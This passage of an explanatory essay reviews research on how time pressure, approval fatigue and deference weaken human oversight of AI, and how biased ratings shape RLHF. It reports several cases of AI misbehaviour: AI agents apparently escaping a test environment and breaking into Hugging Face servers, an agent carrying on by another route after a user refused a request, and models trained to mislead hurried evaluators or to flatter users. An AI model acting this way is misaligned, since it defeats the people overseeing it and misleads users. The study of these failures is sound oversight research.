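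In a separate experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off every five minutes. People who had worked under the timer behaved much the same after it was gone. If this also happens over longer periods, careful checking may not return as soon as an employer removes a timer. But the experiment took only 20 minutes, so it is weak evidence about habits formed over months.

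More time to decide can also increase reliance on AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people were more likely to switch from their first decision to the AI's when they had longer to decide. Reconsidering takes time, so a person in a hurry may stick with a first answer. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work by Cao and colleagues in which time pressure increased or decreased reliance depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

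Slower decisions may also make people more sceptical without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were better at resisting wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. Nobody assigned them to decide slowly, so they may have spent longer on the cases where they already had doubts.

An experiment on writing suggests that extra time mainly helps people who start by thinking for themselves. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people seven documents about a polluted water supply and asked them to argue for or against a company's offer to deal with the contamination. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot from the start, some only near the end, and some not at all.

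With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot only at the beginning scored 3.80 on average, and those without it scored 2.75. With 30 minutes, people who had it from the start tended to do worse than those who began alone. They gained little from the extra 20 minutes and remembered less of the documents than people who never had the chatbot. An overseer who begins with the AI's own summary could also gain little from extra time, although checking an AI's work is a different task from writing an argument.

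### How people cut corners when supervising agents

The experiments so far involve single answers. An AI agent may produce hundreds of lines of code, which take far longer to check. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its work without much thought, then ran a laboratory study with 36 programmers.

The people interviewed said they checked less when they were in a hurry. One explained, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality." They skimmed summaries, approved commands without examining them, or checked only whether the finished program ran, and one watched YouTube while the agent worked.

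Some of this was reasonable, because people checked important work more closely than unimportant work and spent the time they saved on other things. Suppose one output in 50 has a fault that takes an hour to repair. Checking every output would save at most 1.2 minutes of repairs per output on average, so a ten-minute check isn't worth it unless the fault could do more serious harm, such as deleting a customer's records.

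This reasoning fails when people misjudge the risk or don't notice that they have stopped checking. One person relaxed after seeing the agent do well, but success on easy tasks is weak evidence about harder ones. Another said that when they were really busy, they might not realise they were working mindlessly.

In the laboratory, each programmer completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden fault but passed the automatic checks, which the programmers knew covered only basic functions. They had no deadline, yet they fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

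The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped them catch the faults they missed, because a programmer who finds a fault then needs time to fix it.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did more checking than the compulsory test, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, since the total should then be zero. A person with more time but no idea what to test could miss the fault just as easily.

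The programmers did better in the second half of the session, after learning how their first three solutions had turned out. They fixed 51% of the hidden faults, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they aimed their checks better and understood the results better. Practice may explain part of the gain.

Faster checking isn't necessarily less accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors sooner, with no meaningful change in accuracy. The display also made them more confident, which is a drawback if they weren't right more often.

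### Why a high approval rate proves little

Users of Claude Code approve nearly every action it asks about. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93%, then 97% in August 2026. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex, but acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

We can't tell careful users from careless ones by their approval rate unless we also know how many requests were dangerous. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous. One user reads every request, and another refuses 3% of the requests at random.

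| | Approval rate | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 97% | 18 of 20 | 12 of 980 |
| Random user | 97% | about 1 of 20 | about 29 of 980 |

Both users approve 97% of requests, but about 19 dangerous commands get past the random user and only two get past the careful one. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, and a reviewer who approved 97% would look overcautious.

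The rate also covers only the requests that users still see. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off permission requests or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. This could bias the approval rate in either direction. If people turn off the routine requests, the remaining ones should be riskier, and approving 97% of them would be more worrying. But if the most impatient users turn off all requests, those who still answer are the more careful ones.

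Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous. Plans also come up less often and describe in plain language what will happen.

Testers approved most of the commands that Anthropic planted in its test. This is better evidence of careless approval, because Anthropic knew those commands were dangerous. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic published all of these figures to support a feature that replaces human approval with an automatic check.

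Smaller studies support the idea that many people approve requests to get them out of the way. Of 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If a company uses past approvals to decide what an agent may do without asking, a week of hurried clicks before a release could give the agent lasting permission.

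Even careful readers may not be able to tell from a request what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, people had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make the command's effects clear. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains. Because the study analysed only reports of problems, it can't show how often approval fails in general.

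Refusing has its own drawback for someone in a hurry. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the person could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. A user who expects this may see little point in refusing again. In the threshold model, this gives even a user who reads every word a reason to let doubtful requests through.

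### Quotas and timers for paid raters

Paid raters often can't choose how long to spend on a task. In the Guardian article *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, Bansal (2025) described strict time limits for people who rate Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic. One rater said she had to complete dozens of tasks a day at 10 minutes each. Another said her limit had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate replies of around 500 words. She had come to doubt the quality of her work.

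Reading two such replies takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace, which would leave 11 minutes to check the facts and write up the rating. That may be enough for a recipe but probably not for a question about cancer treatment. Google replied that suppliers employ the raters, and that their ratings are one of many pieces of data it combines to help measure its systems but do not directly affect its models. Even if so, hurried ratings could lead Google to misjudge how good its systems are.

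These accounts come from a few workers, and people with complaints are more likely to talk to a journalist. They show that such limits exist, but not how common the limits are or how many ratings they make worse.

Timer experiments are also an imperfect guide to quotas. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown. Hua and colleagues mention a reported target of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control. Under a quota or an average target, people can take time from easy cases and give it to hard ones, which is sensible if they can tell them apart. But AI mistakes often look plausible, as the hidden faults in the programming study did, so a busy person is likely to spend less time on the cases that contain them.

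### Launch dates and shortened testing

Journalists have reported at least two cases in which OpenAI cut the time for testing models before release. The Washington Post article *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, 2024) reported that the company squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May 2024. It had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

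In April 2025, Criddle reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside testers were getting days to examine new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The same month METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time.

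A shorter test can be as good as a longer one. Automated tests can cover in hours what once took people weeks, and none of these reports identifies a dangerous fault that a longer test would have caught. But automation saves the most time on problems people already know to look for. For example, OpenAI's automated evaluations missed the flattery in a later GPT-4o update.

A launch date also puts pressure on a tester's judgment, and faster tests don't remove it. A tester who finds something doubtful the week before release still has to decide whether it is serious enough to justify a delay, and an invitation to the launch party makes it harder to say yes.

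## Do overseers defer to the AI, or to those who employ them?

A tester who keeps quiet to avoid delaying a launch is deferring to an employer. Overseers may also defer to the AI they are checking, if they think it is more accurate or objective than people. Both are forms of status pressure, like a famous club's influence on a football referee or a referee's influence on judo judges. But they call for different remedies, because evidence of the AI's mistakes might help an overseer who defers to the AI, while one who defers to the employer may already know about them.

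If an AI is usually right, a person who cares only about accuracy should often accept its answers, so accepting them isn't always deference. The most useful experiments therefore look at people who follow AI advice even though they have good reason to think it is wrong.

### Wrong advice on easy questions

In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) ran four studies with 1,445 crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. The workers classified images, which they could do perfectly without help, but a substantial share of them followed an AI's recommendation when it was wrong. In an earlier version of the research, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (2023), which covered three studies with 1,085 workers, they followed wrong advice in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks.

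The workers resisted most of the wrong advice, but the tasks were so easy that they had little reason to treat the AI's answers as evidence at all. Liel and Zalmanson think normative pressure explains part of the result, because people see algorithms as a legitimate part of the workplace and feel uncomfortable contradicting them. The workers' discomfort at disagreeing with the AI statistically accounted for some of the conformity.

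Discomfort is an ambiguous measure, however. A worker who suspects that the AI noticed something they missed may also feel uncomfortable, which would be informational influence. Or the worker may be thinking of the client. If they don't know how the client will check the work, they could reasonably assume that the client trusts the AI it supplied and will reject answers that differ from the AI's. They would then be deferring to an employer, although they would appear to be deferring to the AI. In Almog's experiment on Upwork, where workers expected an evaluator to mark them down for using AI, they followed the AI's advice less.

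In the 2023 version, workers also followed the same wrong advice more often when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. An earlier paper, *What if an AI told you that 2 + 2 is 5?* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2021), reported initial results in the same direction for advice attributed to a crowd. If workers had clicked on the suggested answer only to save effort, its source should not have mattered. But they may have trusted algorithms more than people and so looked less carefully at the images.

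Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life. The threshold model predicts this, because the same discomfort matters less when a mistake would be worse for the person deciding. Higher stakes may also have made the workers look more carefully, which would have improved their sensitivity rather than changed their threshold.

### Panels of AI advisers

An overseer may get advice from several AIs at once, for example when a company uses one model to write code and others to review it. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied how people respond to such panels. The study recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and each made 50 predictions. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a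 speed date would want to meet their partner again.

Participants gave an answer, saw advice with short explanations from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final decision. Each AI was right 70% of the time, and participants were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice.

Three advisers were better than one in two of the tasks. Average accuracy on incomes was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on dating was about 68% with three and 64% with one. Panel size made no clear difference to predictions about reoffending. Five advisers were not clearly better than one in any task, but each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small gain.

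Agreement within the panel had a much larger effect. When all three AIs contradicted a participant's correct first answer about someone's income, the participant kept that answer only 21% of the time. This rose to 60% when one of the three AIs agreed with the participant. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

This looks like the pressure that a unanimous majority put on Deutsch and Gerard's students, but unanimity is also evidence. Suppose that both answers are equally likely at the outset, and that everyone's mistakes are independent. If m is the panel's majority minus its minority, the odds that the panel is right and the participant is wrong are:

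(0.70/0.30)^m × (0.36/0.64)

The first part is the evidence from the AIs, and the second accounts for the participant's own 64% accuracy. The table compares the result with how often participants in the five-AI groups switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it.

| Panel's vote against the participant | Chance the panel is right, if mistakes are independent | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating |
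|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 97% | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 88% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 57% | 30% | 21% | 28% |

By this calculation, a person who cared only about accuracy would have switched every time, since the panel is always more likely to be right. Participants switched less often, especially in the reoffending and dating tasks. They were more willing to follow a unanimous panel, but we would expect that from people who treat agreement as evidence, so social pressure isn't needed to explain it.

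But the AIs' mistakes were probably not independent. All of the AIs in a task were simple models trained on the same 500 cases, so they were likely to make some of the same mistakes. The income results suggest that this mattered a lot. When participants disagreed with a unanimous panel of five, they switched to its answer 88% of the time, and their final answers were right 56% of the time. Since they kept their first answers in the other 12% of these cases, the panel's accuracy must have been between 44% and 68%. That is far below 97%, and it may have been no better than the accuracy of the participants' first answers.

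*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) points out that each person in a human group is a distinct source of knowledge. Several AIs may not be distinct sources, especially if they share training data or are copies of one model. They can then agree without being much more accurate than one of them alone, like gymnastics judges who follow a colleague.

People who overestimate the value of such agreement may be making a statistical mistake rather than deferring. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found a related mistake among professional radiologists, who treated an AI's predictions as independent of their own information even though the two were correlated. They also gave the predictions too little weight, so they were not deferring to the AI.

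Tsuchiya and Baba argue that their participants were partly counting votes and partly conforming. One of their reasons is that accuracy did not keep rising as panels grew, as it should have with vote counting alone. But counting votes helps much less when advisers share mistakes. They also found that participants who felt more pressure from the AIs switched more often, but only in one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, which could easily be chance. On average, participants rated the pressure at no more than 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6.

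Some participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's study described social pressure. One wrote that when the AIs formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along." For 88 of the 348 participants, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the panel's three AIs human faces, names and a conversational style. If people followed the panel mainly for social reasons, these human features should have made them follow it more, but the features had no clear effect on how much participants relied on the advice or how accurate they were.

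In the reoffending and dating tasks, people followed a panel of five AIs less often when one of them dissented, though this was not clear in the income task. The dissent did not clearly help people resist a wrong majority. In the reoffending task, they kept a correct answer 58% of the time against a unanimous panel and 50% of the time when one AI dissented, a difference that could be chance. They were also less likely to accept a correct majority's answer when one AI dissented. Dissent may have made people more reluctant to switch without making them better at recognising bad advice.

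### Titles, rules and the power to punish

Zhong's doctoral thesis at the University of Bath, *Understanding Social Influence on Decision-Making in Human-AI Teams* (2024), compared humans and AI as sources of influence. Zhong found that the two had about the same informational influence, but that normative influence was stronger in human teams. People seem to treat an AI's opinion as evidence about as readily as a person's, but to care less about its approval.

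This is compatible with Liel and Zalmanson's finding that workers followed an algorithm more often than they followed people, because the study measured how often workers followed each source, whatever their reason. Workers could follow an algorithm more because they think it is more accurate, even if they would feel worse about contradicting a person.

Zhong also tested the effects of an adviser's title and power separately. Presenting an adviser as a formal authority did not significantly change people's decisions, whether the adviser was human or AI. People made worse decisions when an authority figure could decide whether to punish them, and a human and an AI with this power had similar effects.

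Most AI systems cannot punish the people who check them, but employers can. An employer can give an AI some of this power, for example by letting an automated system score raters and decide who gets more work. A rater who defers to that system may do so because they fear losing work rather than because they trust its judgment.

People may also obey an AI without any threat. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026), 977 Americans watched 20 coins disappear from a screen, one every second. They could press a button at any time and keep 10 cents for each coin left. A rule required them to wait until a sign changed, which took 12 seconds and so cost them $1.20. Breaking the rule harmed nobody and carried no penalty.

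When the instructions attributed the rule to ChatGPT, 64.3% of participants followed it, compared with 63.9% when the instructions attributed it to another person. The rule contained no information about how to earn more, so participants had no informational reason to follow it.

The experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT has the authority of a boss. The human who supposedly set the rule was just another user of the same recruitment website. Participants in both groups also received the rule from the researchers, so they may have been obeying the researchers regardless of who had chosen it. In a workplace, it is similarly hard to tell whether overseers are deferring to an AI or to their employer, because the AI's recommendations usually reach them through software that the employer selected.

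### Fair and discriminatory AI in hiring and lending

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

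The applicants were real people who had earlier taken part in a related experiment. Some decisions depended on how many sums an applicant had solved in five minutes, and others on how much borrowed money the applicant had paid back. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

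Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, even though they knew about its bias and could overrule it. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI it turned into a preference for men.

But participants did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI. Their behaviour is therefore poor evidence of deference to AI, even though a warning about discrimination made no difference.

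The payment scheme may be another reason the warning had so little effect. Participants earned money for picking good performers and lost nothing by discriminating. The generic AI was also better at predicting performance (about 91% accurate, compared with 85% for the fair one), although the researchers did not test either on a separate set of applicants. A participant who wanted to earn as much as possible had no reason to trust the discriminatory AI less.

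Gaudeul and colleagues then held interviews and small workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer's view and expressed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They would accept an AI's discrimination if it served the organisation's norms and objectives.

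The interviews suggest that overseers defer to their employers, whereas the experiment found little deference to the AI. The interviews are limited evidence, because the 13 volunteers may differ from the other participants, and what people say about a conflict may differ from what they would do in one. The experiment did not vary what an employer wanted. An overseer who follows company policy may also just be doing the job as the company defines it. The participants asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI, which suggests that some would intervene more if their employers told them to.

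### The dismissals at OpenAI

A public dispute in October 2026 concerned OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company dismissed them for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave few further details.

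The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

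The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, and both could be partly true. The researchers might have broken a rule while trying to do useful safety work, and OpenAI might have enforced that rule more strictly because the work was inconvenient. Resolving this would require knowing what the researchers shared, what the policy allowed, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches that did not involve safety.

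The case also does not show that anyone at OpenAI changed a judgement about a model because of pressure. The three researchers seem to have been willing to take risks, so little can be inferred from their conduct about how more cautious colleagues behave. They wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Their concern is reasonable, but it is a prediction by people in a dispute with the company.

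Still, the dismissals could influence other overseers even if OpenAI's account is correct. In the threshold model, the social cost of intervening depends on what the overseer expects to happen. A tester who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the company fired people for raising problems may hesitate to raise one. A company that has good reasons for a dismissal but cannot explain them publicly may discourage its staff from reporting problems without meaning to. Researchers could test this by comparing how many doubtful findings OpenAI's staff reported before and after October, allowing for changes in the models they were testing.

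### Separating deference from belief

If an overseer approves a faulty output that an AI recommended, the decision alone is not enough to tell why. To find out, researchers can change the social situation while keeping the evidence the same.

One way to test whether overseers defer to the AI is to change only the apparent source of the advice. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish doctors descriptions of patients with possible urinary tract infections. They then showed the doctors a diagnostic result, presented as either an AI's prediction or a common dipstick test of the same accuracy. If doctors in such an experiment follow the AI more than the test, accuracy cannot justify the difference. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) uses a similar design, in which education experts reviewed identical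 student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as either a human's or an AI's.

A label naming the source of advice can change what people believe as well as how much pressure they feel. A doctor may doubt an AI's stated accuracy but not a familiar test's. Researchers can check this by privately asking participants how likely the advice is to be right, and paying them more for accurate estimates. If an overseer privately estimates an 80% chance that an output is faulty, but approves it when the employer is watching and stops it when nobody is, the AI has not persuaded the overseer that the output is sound.

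An experiment that separates deference to the AI from deference to the employer needs to vary both whether the AI makes a recommendation and whether the employer sees the decision. Suppose four groups of overseers review outputs with the same planted faults. Two groups see an AI recommend approval and two get no recommendation. Within each pair, one group decides anonymously, while the other knows that a manager who wants to launch will see each decision. The numbers below are invented to show how to read the results.

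| | Faults approved anonymously | Faults approved when the manager can see |
|---|---|---|
| No AI recommendation | 10% | 15% |
| AI recommends approval | 30% | 50% |

When overseers decide anonymously, the AI's advice raises the rate of wrong approvals by 20 percentage points. This probably reflects trust in the AI or less careful checking, although Deutsch and Gerard's students sometimes felt social pressure even when anonymous. Without the AI, the manager raises the rate by only 5 points.

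Together they add 40 points, which is 15 more than the sum of their separate effects. The extra 15 points appear only when the manager can see the decision, so deference to the AI alone doesn't explain them. The overseers may be afraid to contradict a system that the manager trusts, or they may be using its recommendation as an excuse to give the manager what he wants. Repeating the experiment with a manager who wants to find faults would help distinguish these explanations. An overseer looking for an excuse to please that manager would have no reason to accept the AI's advice, while one afraid to contradict a trusted system might still accept it.

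## What happens when pressured ratings train a model?

When a manager's presence leads an overseer to approve a faulty output, the mistake may affect only that output. A rater's mistake can spread much further, because developers use ratings to train models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the three stages of the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

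1. Developers train a language model on examples of good responses.
2. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer.
3. Developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

In the third stage, the reward model scores answers in place of the raters. If a timer gave the raters a bad habit, the reward model can repeat it on new answers long after the raters have finished.

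### From ratings to scores

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The standard Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is called the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training works backwards from the raters' choices to the scores that best fit them. If a share P of raters prefer A, the best-fitting lead for A is ln(P / (1 − P)).

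Suppose two answers are equally good, but one sounds more confident. Careful raters split 50–50, so the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers should be ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. Hurried raters have no time to check the facts and pick the confident answer 60% of the time, so the model learns a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 in favour of that answer. If this happens across many pairs, the model will learn to score confident answers higher in general.

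Collecting more ratings doesn't help. With 100 independent ratings, the standard error of the 60% figure is about 5 percentage points, so a developer might suspect that the lead was partly luck. With 10,000 ratings, it is about half a point. The developer can then be almost certain that these raters prefer the confident answer, but that answer is still no better than the other one.

Random mistakes do less harm than a shared bias, which can reverse the order of two answers. If a fifth of the raters click without reading, two equally good answers still split 50–50. If careful raters prefer A by 80% to 20%, the same random clicking reduces A's share to 74% and shrinks the score gap from 1.39 to 1.05, but A stays ahead. Now suppose careful raters prefer a cautious answer to a confident one by 55% to 45%. If hurrying shifts ten percentage points to the confident answer, it wins by 55% to 45%.

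The bias can shift the overall preference without affecting every rater. In an example by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, strain affects 20% of ratings and makes those raters 15 points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer. The overall preference moves from 50% to 53%, a score gap of 0.12. They add that raters who share a vendor, a schedule and the same upsetting material may make similar mistakes. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. This makes the developer's estimate less precise and does not remove the bias.

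These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that distressed raters come to favour emotionally validating answers, but nobody has yet measured this in the ratings that train commercial models.

### Mistakes that accuracy checks miss

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how much damage wrong ratings do by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a public dataset before training reward models on it. Randomly swapping about 16% of pairs halved a small reward model's average score gap between preferred and rejected answers, while halving a larger model's gap took about 33%. When 10% of pairs were swapped, the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would probably not have noticed the problem.

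Even when the mistakes were random, the reward model's scores depended more on answer length as mistakes became more common. With half the pairs swapped, the ratings contained no information about quality, but the model's scores still partly tracked length.

When Wu reversed the ratings on the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences, the training signal stayed largely intact, but reversing the 30% that were the closest calls nearly destroyed it. This is worrying because moderate social pressure mostly affects close calls. However, Wu reversed every rating in the chosen group, and real pressure would change only some of them.

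A shared bias can be even harder to detect than random mistakes. In the example of the two equally good answers, a reward model that always predicts that raters will prefer the more confident answer would match 60% of hurried ratings but only 50% of careful ones. If the developer tests the model on more hurried ratings, the bias will raise its score.

Asking raters to explain their choices may not expose the problem either. Wu had 50 people choose between AI answers and then justify their choices, but sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They didn't notice the swap in 91% of these 200 cases, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer.

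### How training enlarges a small bias

The third stage of training can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. In an idealised version, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference in scores and λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Suppose the language model initially gives the confident and the cautious answer equally often, and the reward model has learned the gap of 0.41 from hurried raters.

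| Penalty strength λ | Odds of the confident answer multiply by | Share of confident answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |

At λ = 1 the model reproduces the raters' 60–40 split. As the penalty weakens, the model exaggerates the split until it almost never gives the cautious answer. Even the gap of 0.12 from the strained-raters example would lead the model to give the less cautious answer 77% of the time at λ = 0.1. Real training only approximates this formula, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

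Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied this process for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

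Shapira and colleagues then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement scored higher, and rarer on the others. Optimisation therefore strengthens whatever the scores favour, including honesty. The experiment doesn't show why some scores favoured agreement, but the researchers suggest that raters may prefer replies that feel supportive, or may share the user's mistake.

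### Training models to convince hurried people

The best-known experiment on this problem is now mainly of historical interest, because it used small, older models and later researchers found serious faults in it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks and had people judge the models' answers before and after training. In the first task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a short program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it.

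Evaluators approved more answers after training, but the answers were barely more accurate. The last two columns show how often evaluators approved a wrong answer.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general votes on chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, human judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
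| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming task best shows how a model can adapt to the habits of its judges. In a pilot study, evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, its incorrect programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

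However, the experiment doesn't show what time limits do to training, because the limits applied to the people who judged the finished models. The evaluators who made the human judgements behind the second row had no time limit, and no unhurried evaluators judged the finished models for comparison.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a bigger problem in the code for the story task. During training, the code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given the question and the argument but none of the story. The language model often couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it, so training could reward little except making an answer sound right.

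Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the first row of the table, using full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so using full stories explains much of the improvement. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, although about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut off in its training.

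According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation. They are partly right, because the stories take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a rater with three minutes can't check much more than the reward model could. But a rater's deadline doesn't stop the language model from reading the story. The original results therefore show what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has the evidence, and they probably exaggerate the effect of hurried judges alone.

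*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. This again shows that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls, but it does not show that pressure on the evaluators was responsible.

### The agreeable GPT-4o update

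The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the clearest case of user feedback contributing to a fault in a widely used model. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said its early assessment was that several changes, each beneficial when viewed alone, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably worsened the problem because it can favour agreeable answers. The company has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs-based reward contributed.

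Before release, OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and its trial with users relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with users' preferences between answers and how much they used the model. If people like flattery, a more flattering model will score better in such a trial. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

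The users who clicked the buttons had no quota and no employer watching them, so the case offers little evidence about pressure on raters. But it suggests that a preference shared by many people can change a model even when nobody intends it.

### Models that follow the grader

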